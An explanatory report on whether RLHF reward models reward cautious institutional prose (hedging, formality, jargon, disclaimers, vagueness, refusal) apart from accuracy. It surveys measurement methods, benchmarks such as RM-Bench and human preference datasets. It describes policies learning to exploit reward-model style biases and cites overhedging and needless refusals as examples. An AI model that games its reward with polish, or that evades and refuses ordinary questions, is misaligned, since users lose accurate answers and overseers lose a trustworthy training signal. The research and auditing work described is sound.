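# Do reward models favor cautious institutional prose, independent of accuracy?

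## What is a reward model, and what counts as cautious institutional prose?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that predicts how much people would like the response. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers collect human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

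The score only stands in for human approval, so training can teach a chatbot a writing habit that raises the score whether or not it improves the answers. One suspected habit is "cautious institutional prose", the style of an official statement: long, formal, technical, vague, hedged, neutral and ready to decline requests. The question is whether reward models, and the human raters whose judgments they are trained on, favor such prose when it is no more accurate than a plainer answer.

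### How raters choose

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred response in each pair marked. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for collecting it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking can be broken into pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a more common interface asks for a position on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale may have five points, which allows a tie, or eight, which doesn't. Developers usually keep only the winner and discard the strength of the preference.

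As Lambert points out, the response a rater chooses only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. OpenAI also told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data, and reversed that order only for its final evaluations. Raters often disagree, too. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

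### From choices to scores

To build the reward model, developers typically take an existing language model and replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score, r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, then connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 2. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise calls a reward model a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. It also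 notes that experts, other AI systems and automatic checkers can supply the labels instead of ordinary raters.

To fit the reward model, the training program computes a loss for each pair of responses, −log P(winner preferred to loser), and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so wrong predictions change the parameters more than right ones.

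*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the text and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses. Style can affect the score because the features are whatever the network represents about a text, and the loss does not separate substance from style. If winning responses contain bulleted lists more often than losing ones, a positive weight on lists can lower the loss, regardless of why the raters preferred those responses.

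OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted only 72% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from, and 70% of the choices made by raters left out of training. The raters agreed with each other at roughly the same rate.

### From scores to a trained model

The language model under training is the policy. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, this can push the policy toward odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and maximize the average of

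r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to that response, π_ref(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it, and β the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses as its starting point. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a formal answer and a plain one are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model scores the formal one a point higher, the ideal policy with β at 0.5 will favor the formal answer by e² to 1, or about seven to one. Real training only approximates this ideal, so how far a chatbot's style moves has to be measured by experiment.

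Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without changing the policy. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling adds a step, training the policy on the highest-scoring responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the policy can still learn any stylistic preference in the data. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade a response or to say which of two is better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. An LLM judge is often given both responses at once, while a reward model scores each one alone, as *JudgeBench*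 (2024) explains. Judges are also used in training. According to *Focal Reward* (2026), alignment work on open-ended writing often relies on AI judges that grade against a rubric, a list of separate criteria.

### The features, one at a time

The example answers below all start from the same facts about whether a person on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye.

| Feature | Answer | Does it answer the question? |
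|---|---|---|
| None (plain statement) | No. The wall is far too narrow to see from that distance. | Yes |
| Hedge | I think the answer is no. The wall is probably too narrow to see from that distance. | Yes |
| Length | No, a person on the Moon could not see the Great Wall of China. The reason is its width. The wall is narrow, and from as far away as the Moon, something that narrow is too small to see. | Yes |
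| Heavy formatting | Short answer: no. Key factors: (1) the wall is narrow; (2) the Moon is far away. | Yes |
| Formality | An observer on the Moon would be unable to discern the Great Wall, owing to its insufficient width. | Yes |
| Jargon | No. At lunar distance the wall's angular width falls far below the resolution limit of human vision. | Yes |
| Disclaimer | No. The wall is far too narrow to see from that distance. As an AI model I can make mistakes, so please check an official source. | Yes |
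| Vagueness | The visibility of a structure from space depends on several factors, including its size and the distance. | No |
| Neutrality | Some people say that the wall is visible from the Moon, while others dispute this. | No |
| Refusal | I'm not able to help with questions about what is visible from the Moon. | No |

The hedged answer is very different from the vague one, though people often confuse them. The hedged answer commits to "no" but lowers the stated confidence. The vague answer makes a true statement with complete confidence, but it tells the reader nothing new.

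The terms for confidence come from linguistics. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with the capital of Mauritania. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" contains a strengthener, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" contains a weakener, the paper's term for a hedge. Strengtheners aren't part of cautious institutional prose, but they matter as the opposite end of the scale from hedges.

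The neutral answer correctly reports a disagreement but doesn't indicate which side is right. A refusal gives no information about the wall or the dispute. When a model could properly have answered, vagueness, neutrality and refusal can all be evasive, but a hedge on its own is not. A disclaimer can look like a hedge, but it is a general warning about the speaker and doesn't weaken the claim itself. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which tests automated audits of model behavior, separates the two by using one program to count hedges and another to detect disclaimers.

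Real answers mix these features. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the ball's weight, the pumpkin's material and the distance, and only then mentioned the pumpkin breaking. OpenAI's researchers called this overhedging. They suggested that because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, raters may have tended to reward hedges, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

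That is an early written version of what was only a suspicion. The researchers chose the example by hand and did not track the behavior quantitatively. The pumpkin answer is hedged, long, and slow to commit, so even if it scored well, nobody could tell from the example which feature was responsible.

### What "independent of accuracy" means, and what counts as bias

A reward model favors a feature independently of accuracy when it scores a response with that feature higher than an alternative that is at least as accurate. Two responses can differ in hedges, length, formatting, formality, jargon or disclaimers and still make the same claim, right or wrong. Vagueness, neutrality and refusal tend to remove the claim. The vague answer about the wall contains nothing false, but it omits the correct "no", so this report counts it as less accurate than an answer that includes it.

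Reward models should give credit for some kinds of style. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and hedging is the honest way to state a claim the evidence leaves open. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* includes an audit that sets 67% as the minimum rate at which a well-calibrated model (one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right) should hedge on contested topics. Lambert goes further and argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, and that critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style" miss much of its value.

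In other cases, the style merely appears alongside good answers. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", which was wrong. The other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should verify with up-to-date sources. The rater picked the second answer, but the label records only the choice, so we can't tell whether the reason was the correct name or the careful tone. The caveat may even have been useful, since presidents do change.

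A toy reward model with two features makes the problem exact. Let a response earn *a* points for being correct and *b* points for carrying a caveat. In the South African pair the gap is *a* + *b*, so every model in which the two weights add up to 1 predicts the rater's choice with the same 73%. On other pairs the same models come apart:

| Weights | Correct with caveat beats wrong without | Correct with caveat beats correct without | Correct without caveat beats wrong with |
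|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3 | 73% | 57% | 60% |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | 73% | 73% | 27% |

The model in the top row rewards only correctness. The middle one has learned to reward caveats themselves because they tend to accompany correct answers. It still ranks correct answers above wrong ones, but it favors the more cautious of two equally correct answers. The model in the bottom row puts style above correctness, so it prefers a wrong answer with the caveat to a correct one without it. No one could distinguish these three models using only preference pairs like the South African one.

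Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define these biases as consistent and undesirable preferences of a reward model. A stylistic bias is therefore a consistent bonus for a stylistic feature that does not improve the response. The middle and bottom rows both meet this definition, assuming the caveat adds nothing useful. Credit for a warranted hedge is not a bias because the hedge improves the response, and a single odd score on one unusual pair does not show a consistent preference.

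This definition has to apply to each feature separately, because there is no reason to expect raters to treat the features as a unit. In its guidelines for final evaluations, OpenAI asked for clear language and warned against long or rambling answers. It said that a response to a question with a false premise, such as why Hillary Clinton went to jail, should refute the premise and not reply "It's not totally clear". But OpenAI also told raters to reward epistemic humility. A rater who followed all of these instructions would mark answers down for length and vagueness and up for hedging, and these effects could cancel out in a single score for "institutional tone".

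These features also often occur together. Technical answers are often longer, and formal ones often carry disclaimers, so a correlation between jargon and high scores may reflect length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore reject simple correlation as a test. They treat length, list structure, jargon and vagueness as separate features, and compare versions of a response that differ mainly in one of them. Wang and colleagues warn that changing one attribute of a text can change others too. For example, a rewrite that adds technical terms may also add words.

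## How can a preference for style be measured apart from accuracy?

The easiest way to look for a style bias is to take existing responses and check whether those with a feature score higher than those without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the naive method:

naive effect = (average score of responses with the feature) − (average score of responses without it)

The same idea applies to human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the training data of four reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. But when a language model rewrote answers so that jargon was the main difference, raters chose the jargon version only about 21% of the time. The comparison is rough because the raters and questions differed between the two datasets, but the gap probably arises because jargon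 in ordinary responses appears alongside other things people like.

Confounding can make a reward model appear to favor a style it ignores. If a reward model ignored jargon but added one point for every 100 words, and responses with jargon averaged 100 words longer, the naive estimate of jargon's effect would be one point, all of it due to length.

A regression can fix this mistake. It estimates the contributions of several features at once, so with word counts included it would attribute the point to length. But it can only adjust for features that someone has measured, and accuracy is usually the hardest one to measure. If technical answers are also right more often, and nobody has labeled which answers are right, the regression will attribute the effect of correctness to jargon. It is also hard to separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together. Correlations and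 regressions can therefore identify features that might affect the score, but they can't show that adding a feature would raise the score.

### Rewriting the same answer

To show that, researchers compare versions of one response that differ mainly in the feature, which they call counterfactual pairs. The quantity of interest is then the average treatment effect, a term from medical trials:

effect = average of [r(response with the feature) − r(same response without it)]

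In practice a language model writes the second version, and it rarely changes only what it should. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews. They chose a feature that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel, and misspelled 30% of the words in the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to change only the opening, also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

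RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) solves this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o took the corrected review and restored the opening vowel, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. In general, the first rewrite removes the feature if the original has it or adds it if not, and the second reverses that change. RATE then compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

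Reber and colleagues then varied the share of misspelled words. As that share grew, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. For real reward models, the naive method also gave much larger effects for length and complexity than RATE did.

RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the reward model reacts to them in the same way whether or not the feature is present. Typo correction meets the first assumption because GPT-4o fixes typos whatever else it is changing. Several features of cautious institutional prose may not meet it. For example, adding hedges makes a text longer and removing them makes it shorter, so the two rewrites differ in length as well as in hedging, and rewriting twice does not cancel that difference.

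Rewriting can also change the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used the RATE procedure, told the model to change nothing else when rewriting for length, but they didn't include this instruction for jargon. One of their examples is a plain sentence about exercise helping to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version adds the claim that exercise makes fat cells break down their fat, and a preference for either version might be due to that claim rather than the jargon. For vagueness, one instruction asked for broad coverage without enough detail, and the other asked for more depth on the most relevant aspect. Some content is inevitably lost, so the result can't be read as a preference about tone alone.

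### Skew rate and miscalibration rate

Once the pairs exist, Bharadwaj and colleagues summarize them with two numbers. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher, and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if most human raters prefer that version, and 0 otherwise. With N pairs:

skew rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

The skew rate is how often the model picks the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. The benchmark for the model's skew rate is the human skew rate, the average of hᵢ. If people prefer numbered steps in 80% of pairs, a good reward model should have a skew rate near 80%, not 50%.

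Here are ten invented pairs, each with two versions of the same answer, one of which has more jargon. The second column is the jargon version's score minus the plain version's.

| Pair | Score difference | Model picks jargon (m) | Majority picks jargon (h) | Disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | +0.4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | +0.8 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 4 | +0.3 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | +0.1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
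| 6 | +0.6 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 7 | +0.2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 9 | −2.4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 10 | −1.7 | 0 | 0 | No |

The model picks jargon in seven pairs out of ten, so its skew rate is 70%. The human skew rate is 40%. The model's choice differs from the human choice in five pairs, so the miscalibration rate is 50%.

Neither number can replace the other. A second model that picked jargon only in pairs 5, 6, 7 and 9 would match the human skew rate of 40%, yet it would disagree with people on eight pairs out of ten. Both rates also leave out the size of the score differences. The average difference in this table is −0.1, which shows a slight penalty for jargon, while the skew rate shows a preference for it, so it's best to report both the average and the skew rate.

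Ten pairs are also far too few. A model that scored responses at random would rate the jargon version higher in at least seven of ten pairs about 17% of the time. Even with 100 pairs, the number Bharadwaj and colleagues used for each feature, the margin of error on a skew rate is still about 10 percentage points either way.

The human labels are also noisy. Three people voted on each pair, and the study's agreement measure counts a 3–0 vote as 100% and a 2–1 vote as 67%. Agreement was 86% for vagueness but only 72% for length, so about one length pair in six had a unanimous vote. Random votes between two options would average 75%. Majorities clearly leaned toward the shorter version, so the length votes are informative in aggregate, but the label on any single pair is weak evidence. Because the vagueness questions required expertise in language-processing research, the three raters for those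 pairs were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was about.

Noise of this kind inflates the miscalibration rate. Suppose that for every answer, 60% of all possible raters would prefer the plain version. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will favor the plain version only 65% of the time. A reward model that always picked the more popular version would still have a miscalibration rate of 35%, purely because of which raters were chosen.

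### Crossing style with correctness

Tests that use questions with known answers don't rely on human taste, because a correct answer should score higher than a wrong one however each is written. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

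RM-Bench tests this with more than 1,300 prompts in chat, math, code and safety, each paired with a correct response and a wrong one. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked that the originals were right and the altered versions wrong. For math and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the wrong response either gives harmful help or refuses needlessly.

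Every response then appears in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Three correct versions and three wrong ones make nine pairings:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
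| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

RM-Bench pairs correct answers with wrong ones in three splits. The correct answer has the more polished style in the Easy split, the styles match in Normal, and the wrong answer is more polished in Hard. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the correct answer higher, and random guessing gives 50%.

The evidence for a style bias is the difference between a model's scores on the three splits. All three test the same facts, so a model unaffected by style would score about the same on each. A low Hard score alone does not prove a style bias, because a model that can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers will also score about 50%.

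The table below compares results from several studies. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a widely used public dataset as a baseline for their method. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a family of models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

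| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | Liu, Yao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B baseline | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | Wang, Donoway and Murfet |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* |
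| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| The same, with more training data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

The model with the best average score in 2024 still chose the polished wrong answer more often than the plain correct one. By 2025 the best model had closed most of the gap, but the Gemma baseline, from 2026, loses 28 points between Normal and Hard. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the correct answer is the plainer one.

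Small differences between rows of the table mean little, because a model's score can vary between studies. The reward model InternLM2-7B scored 45.1% on Hard in the original paper but 58.3% in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The five models tested in *BiasReducer* scored between 45% and 60% on Hard. They did worse, scoring between 20% and 51%, on a companion test built from public votes on chatbot answers, in which style and the voters' preference conflict. The "right" answer in that test is the one people voted for, so it measures agreement with voters rather than accuracy.

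RM-Bench's main limit is that it varies only length and formatting, so it can't measure a preference for hedges, jargon or disclaimers. Even its Normal split doesn't match lengths perfectly, because the detailed wrong answers in the chat part are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) isolates length with a simpler version of the design. For each grade-school math problem, the study used a correct solution, a wrong one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The reward model should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with or without padding. If padding raises that rate, the model rewards length, and if padding lowers it, the model penalizes length.

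### The expected order for hedges

A good reward model shouldn't treat every hedge alike, because a hedge is more appropriate on a wrong answer than on a correct one. Fein and colleagues turned this into an expected order. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty. Then:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

The plain versions begin "The answer is", and the hedged ones begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The researchers tested five reward models on questions from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and math.

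To satisfy this whole order strictly, a reward model must penalize hedges on correct answers and reward them on wrong ones, which it can do only if it can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose instead that a model gives 2 points for a correct answer and always subtracts 0.5 for a hedge. The scores are 2 for C, 1.5 for C+U, −0.5 for I+U and 0 for I, so the confident wrong answer beats the hedged wrong one, which violates the last inequality. A fixed bonus for hedges would violate the first inequality instead.

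Fein and colleagues therefore split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first when neither answer was hedged. A preference for directness is reasonable on questions the model ranked correctly, but on the others it would do better to favor the hedged version. All five models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones.

The order makes sense only if the question is settled. If the question is contested, a flat statement may itself be a mistake, in which case C+U should score higher than C. The test also uses only one hedge, in the first person at the start of the answer, and a reward model might react differently to "possibly" in the middle of a sentence.

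### Searching for biases automatically

All of these designs test a feature that somebody already suspects. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues had language models look for new ones. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that scored 86.5% on RM-Bench Hard. The search works as follows:

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as medical advice or how-to guides, and language models generate user prompts for each. Six open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
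2. A language model sees several answers to one prompt with the scores reversed, and lists features that are more common among the answers that seem to score badly. Those answers are really the reward model's favorites. The reversal encourages the language model to describe flaws. After merging duplicates, the program keeps 64 candidates.
3. A second language model adds each candidate feature to existing answers with as few edits as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
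4. The program discards candidates that the reward model dislikes and candidates that the judge likes. From the rest, it keeps those with the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge.
5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the program repeats steps 3 to 5. The main runs had five rounds.

The search needs a definition of bias that a program can check, so Wang and colleagues use two conditions. For a feature A, R(A) is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A is a bias if

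R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

The second condition stands in for the requirement that the preference be undesirable.

A search that tries hundreds of candidates will find some that pass by luck, so the researchers retested the final candidates on new prompts, with rewriters from three companies. They then went through the candidates by hand and kept only those that people would find undesirable. That left 17, which they tested once more on prompts the search had never used.

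To pass this last test, an effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. Each rewriter's results give a p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were no real effect. The researchers took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it, and multiplied by 17, the number of candidates tested. If the p-values were 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.3, the result would be 0.0002 × 2 × 17 = 0.0068, below their threshold of 0.01. A candidate had to meet this threshold for both the reward model and the judge, and 10 of the 17 did, so a high RM-Bench score evidently doesn't rule out other biases.

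Repeated rounds helped the search find features that a single list of guesses might miss. One candidate began as "minor spelling or typographical errors", which the reward model penalized. Later variations were repeated words, then extra spacing, and finally triple spaces between words, which the reward model rewarded. But the search can only start from features that appear in the sampled answers. When the researchers planted known biases as a check, the language model was less likely to propose a feature that was very rare or nearly universal in the samples.

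The rewriting method is weaker than RATE's. To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as the version without the feature and compared it with a single rewrite. Using three rewriters protects against the quirks of one model, but not against changes that all three tend to make, such as tidying up prose.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed explanations for why a reward model scores one answer above another. A rewriter adds the proposed feature to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the low score rises and the high score falls. Most of the explanations tested failed, even though they sounded plausible. Those that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt passed 35% to 38% of the time, and those from models that He and colleagues trained for the task passed 38% to 48% of the time.

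The search can miss a bias that the reward model and the judge share. If both favor vague answers, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards the candidate. This is a realistic concern because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges favored vague answers more often than people did. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases in LLM judges, avoids the problem by testing candidates on questions with known correct answers and counting how many more mistakes the judge makes. This works only where correct answers exist, so it can't show whether an essay is too formal.

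Wang and colleagues also found that a bias can depend on the kind of prompt. On 512 varied prompts, the Skywork model favored only bold text out of seven formatting features. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists.

### A short audit of one reward model

Anyone who can run a reward model can combine these designs. Rewriting is cheap. In 2024, Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice. The audit below tests one feature, F, which could be hedges, jargon, formality or disclaimers.

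1. Collect 400 questions with known answers, half of them short factual questions and half requests for an explanation. For each, obtain a correct answer (C) and a wrong one (W) of similar length and style.
2. Use a language model to rewrite each answer twice, as in RATE, with instructions to keep every claim and the approximate length. This gives four versions: C, C+F, W and W+F.
3. Read 50 sets without looking at the scores. If the claims changed in more than a few of them, improve the instructions and start again.
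4. Score all 1,600 responses and make the comparisons below.
5. Ask at least five people to choose between C and C+F on 100 of the questions, and calculate the human skew rate and the miscalibration rate.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a rewriter from another company. Report the two kinds of question separately.

| Comparison | What to count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| C+F against C | How often C+F scores higher | Skew rate on correct answers |
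| W+F against W | How often W+F scores higher | Skew rate on wrong answers |
| C against W | How often C scores higher | Whether the model knows the answers |
| C against W+F | How often C scores higher | Whether F can rescue a wrong answer |
| C+F against W | How often C+F scores higher | Whether F can sink a correct one |

With 400 questions, the margin of error on each percentage is about 5 points, and with 200 it is about 7. The model is biased toward F if its skew rate on correct answers is well above the human rate, and the bias is serious if C beats W+F much less often than it beats W. The model is biased against F if C+F beats W less often than C does, as measured in the last row. If C beats W only about half the time, the model doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so the audit can measure its style preference but not whether that preference overrides accuracy.

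Vagueness, neutrality and refusal usually remove the answer, so no C+F exists. Researchers can instead pair C with the evasive version and count how often the evasive version wins. Each win is an error if the model could properly answer the question.

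## What do human raters prefer: hedged, formal or firm answers?

A reward model learns from people's choices, so a bias toward cautious prose could start with the raters. Raters usually mark down a response that withholds an answer to an ordinary request. Their reaction to a neutral or formal tone is much less consistent and can be favorable in one dataset but not in another.

### Seven datasets, one method

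The broadest comparison comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, who analyzed seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that must rebuild each difference from 32 features, using only about four of them for any one pair. The sign of a feature indicates which response has more of it.
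2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these labels correlate with the feature's values.
3. A regression relates each feature to the raters' choices:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. The researchers then convert β into a change in win rate. A change of −14 points means that, at equal length, the response with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other wins 57%.

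*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) introduced an earlier method, which asks a language model to propose the principles behind a set of choices. When Movva and colleagues ran it on the same data, it found broader principles and missed some large effects, including a strong dislike of refusals.

The datasets come from different settings. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, annotators compare responses from an AI assistant. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can question two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better response. The Reddit data pairs comments written by people, and the winner is the one with at least twice as many upvotes as the other. In Community Alignment, raters choose among four responses that one model wrote to reflect different values.

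| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
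| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 |
| LMArena | Markdown formatting | +19 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

In the PRISM rows, raters disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give an opinion. Movva and colleagues think these raters wanted the chatbot to discuss contentious subjects and present several viewpoints. If so, a balanced discussion of abortion would satisfy them, but a statement that the chatbot has no views on abortion would not.

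The rows aren't strictly comparable because each dataset has its own set of features. To check the contrast, the researchers used a language model to look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Preferences in LMArena and Reddit were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. An informal, expressive tone strongly helped a response in LMArena but was the most heavily penalized of the 12 features in PRISM. Flippant jokes helped in Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Direct, on-topic answers did well across the datasets.

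Raters within one dataset differ too. In Community Alignment, how much raters liked responses that promoted "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices" varied with their country. That feature concerns cautious advice rather than cautious wording, but the variation shows that an average preference can hide disagreement among raters.

No row in the table isolates hedges. The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection, so raters may have imposed the 14-point penalty for the missing answer rather than the expressed doubt. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, has a feature closer to a pure hedge, tentative language, which gained 3 points. A formal and bureaucratic tone gained 5, and a definitive answer in place of hedging or refusing gained 9. But only seven of that dataset's 16 features were statistically significant, so effects this small may be noise. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues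 tested the wording more directly by counting hedges in chosen and rejected texts.

### Reversing the votes against refusals

The 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena is partly due to the requests people made. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one chatbot refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

To test how these votes affect a reward model, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs, trained a reward model on the altered data, and ran it on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Changes in performance on other subjects, including math and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

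A fairly small number of votes against refusals can teach a reward model to score safe refusals low. The experiment doesn't show why people voted that way, and the new labels reflect the researchers' judgment about safety, not the voters' preferences. Some of the cases are debatable, such as a request for a dark fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers.

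When the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels, the site's rankings also changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots shifted by at least 50 points.

### What the win rates leave out

Apart from the relabeling experiment, these results are correlations, and each regression adjusts only for length. If noncommittal responses on LMArena are also less creative, the 21-point penalty includes the effect of their lower creativity.
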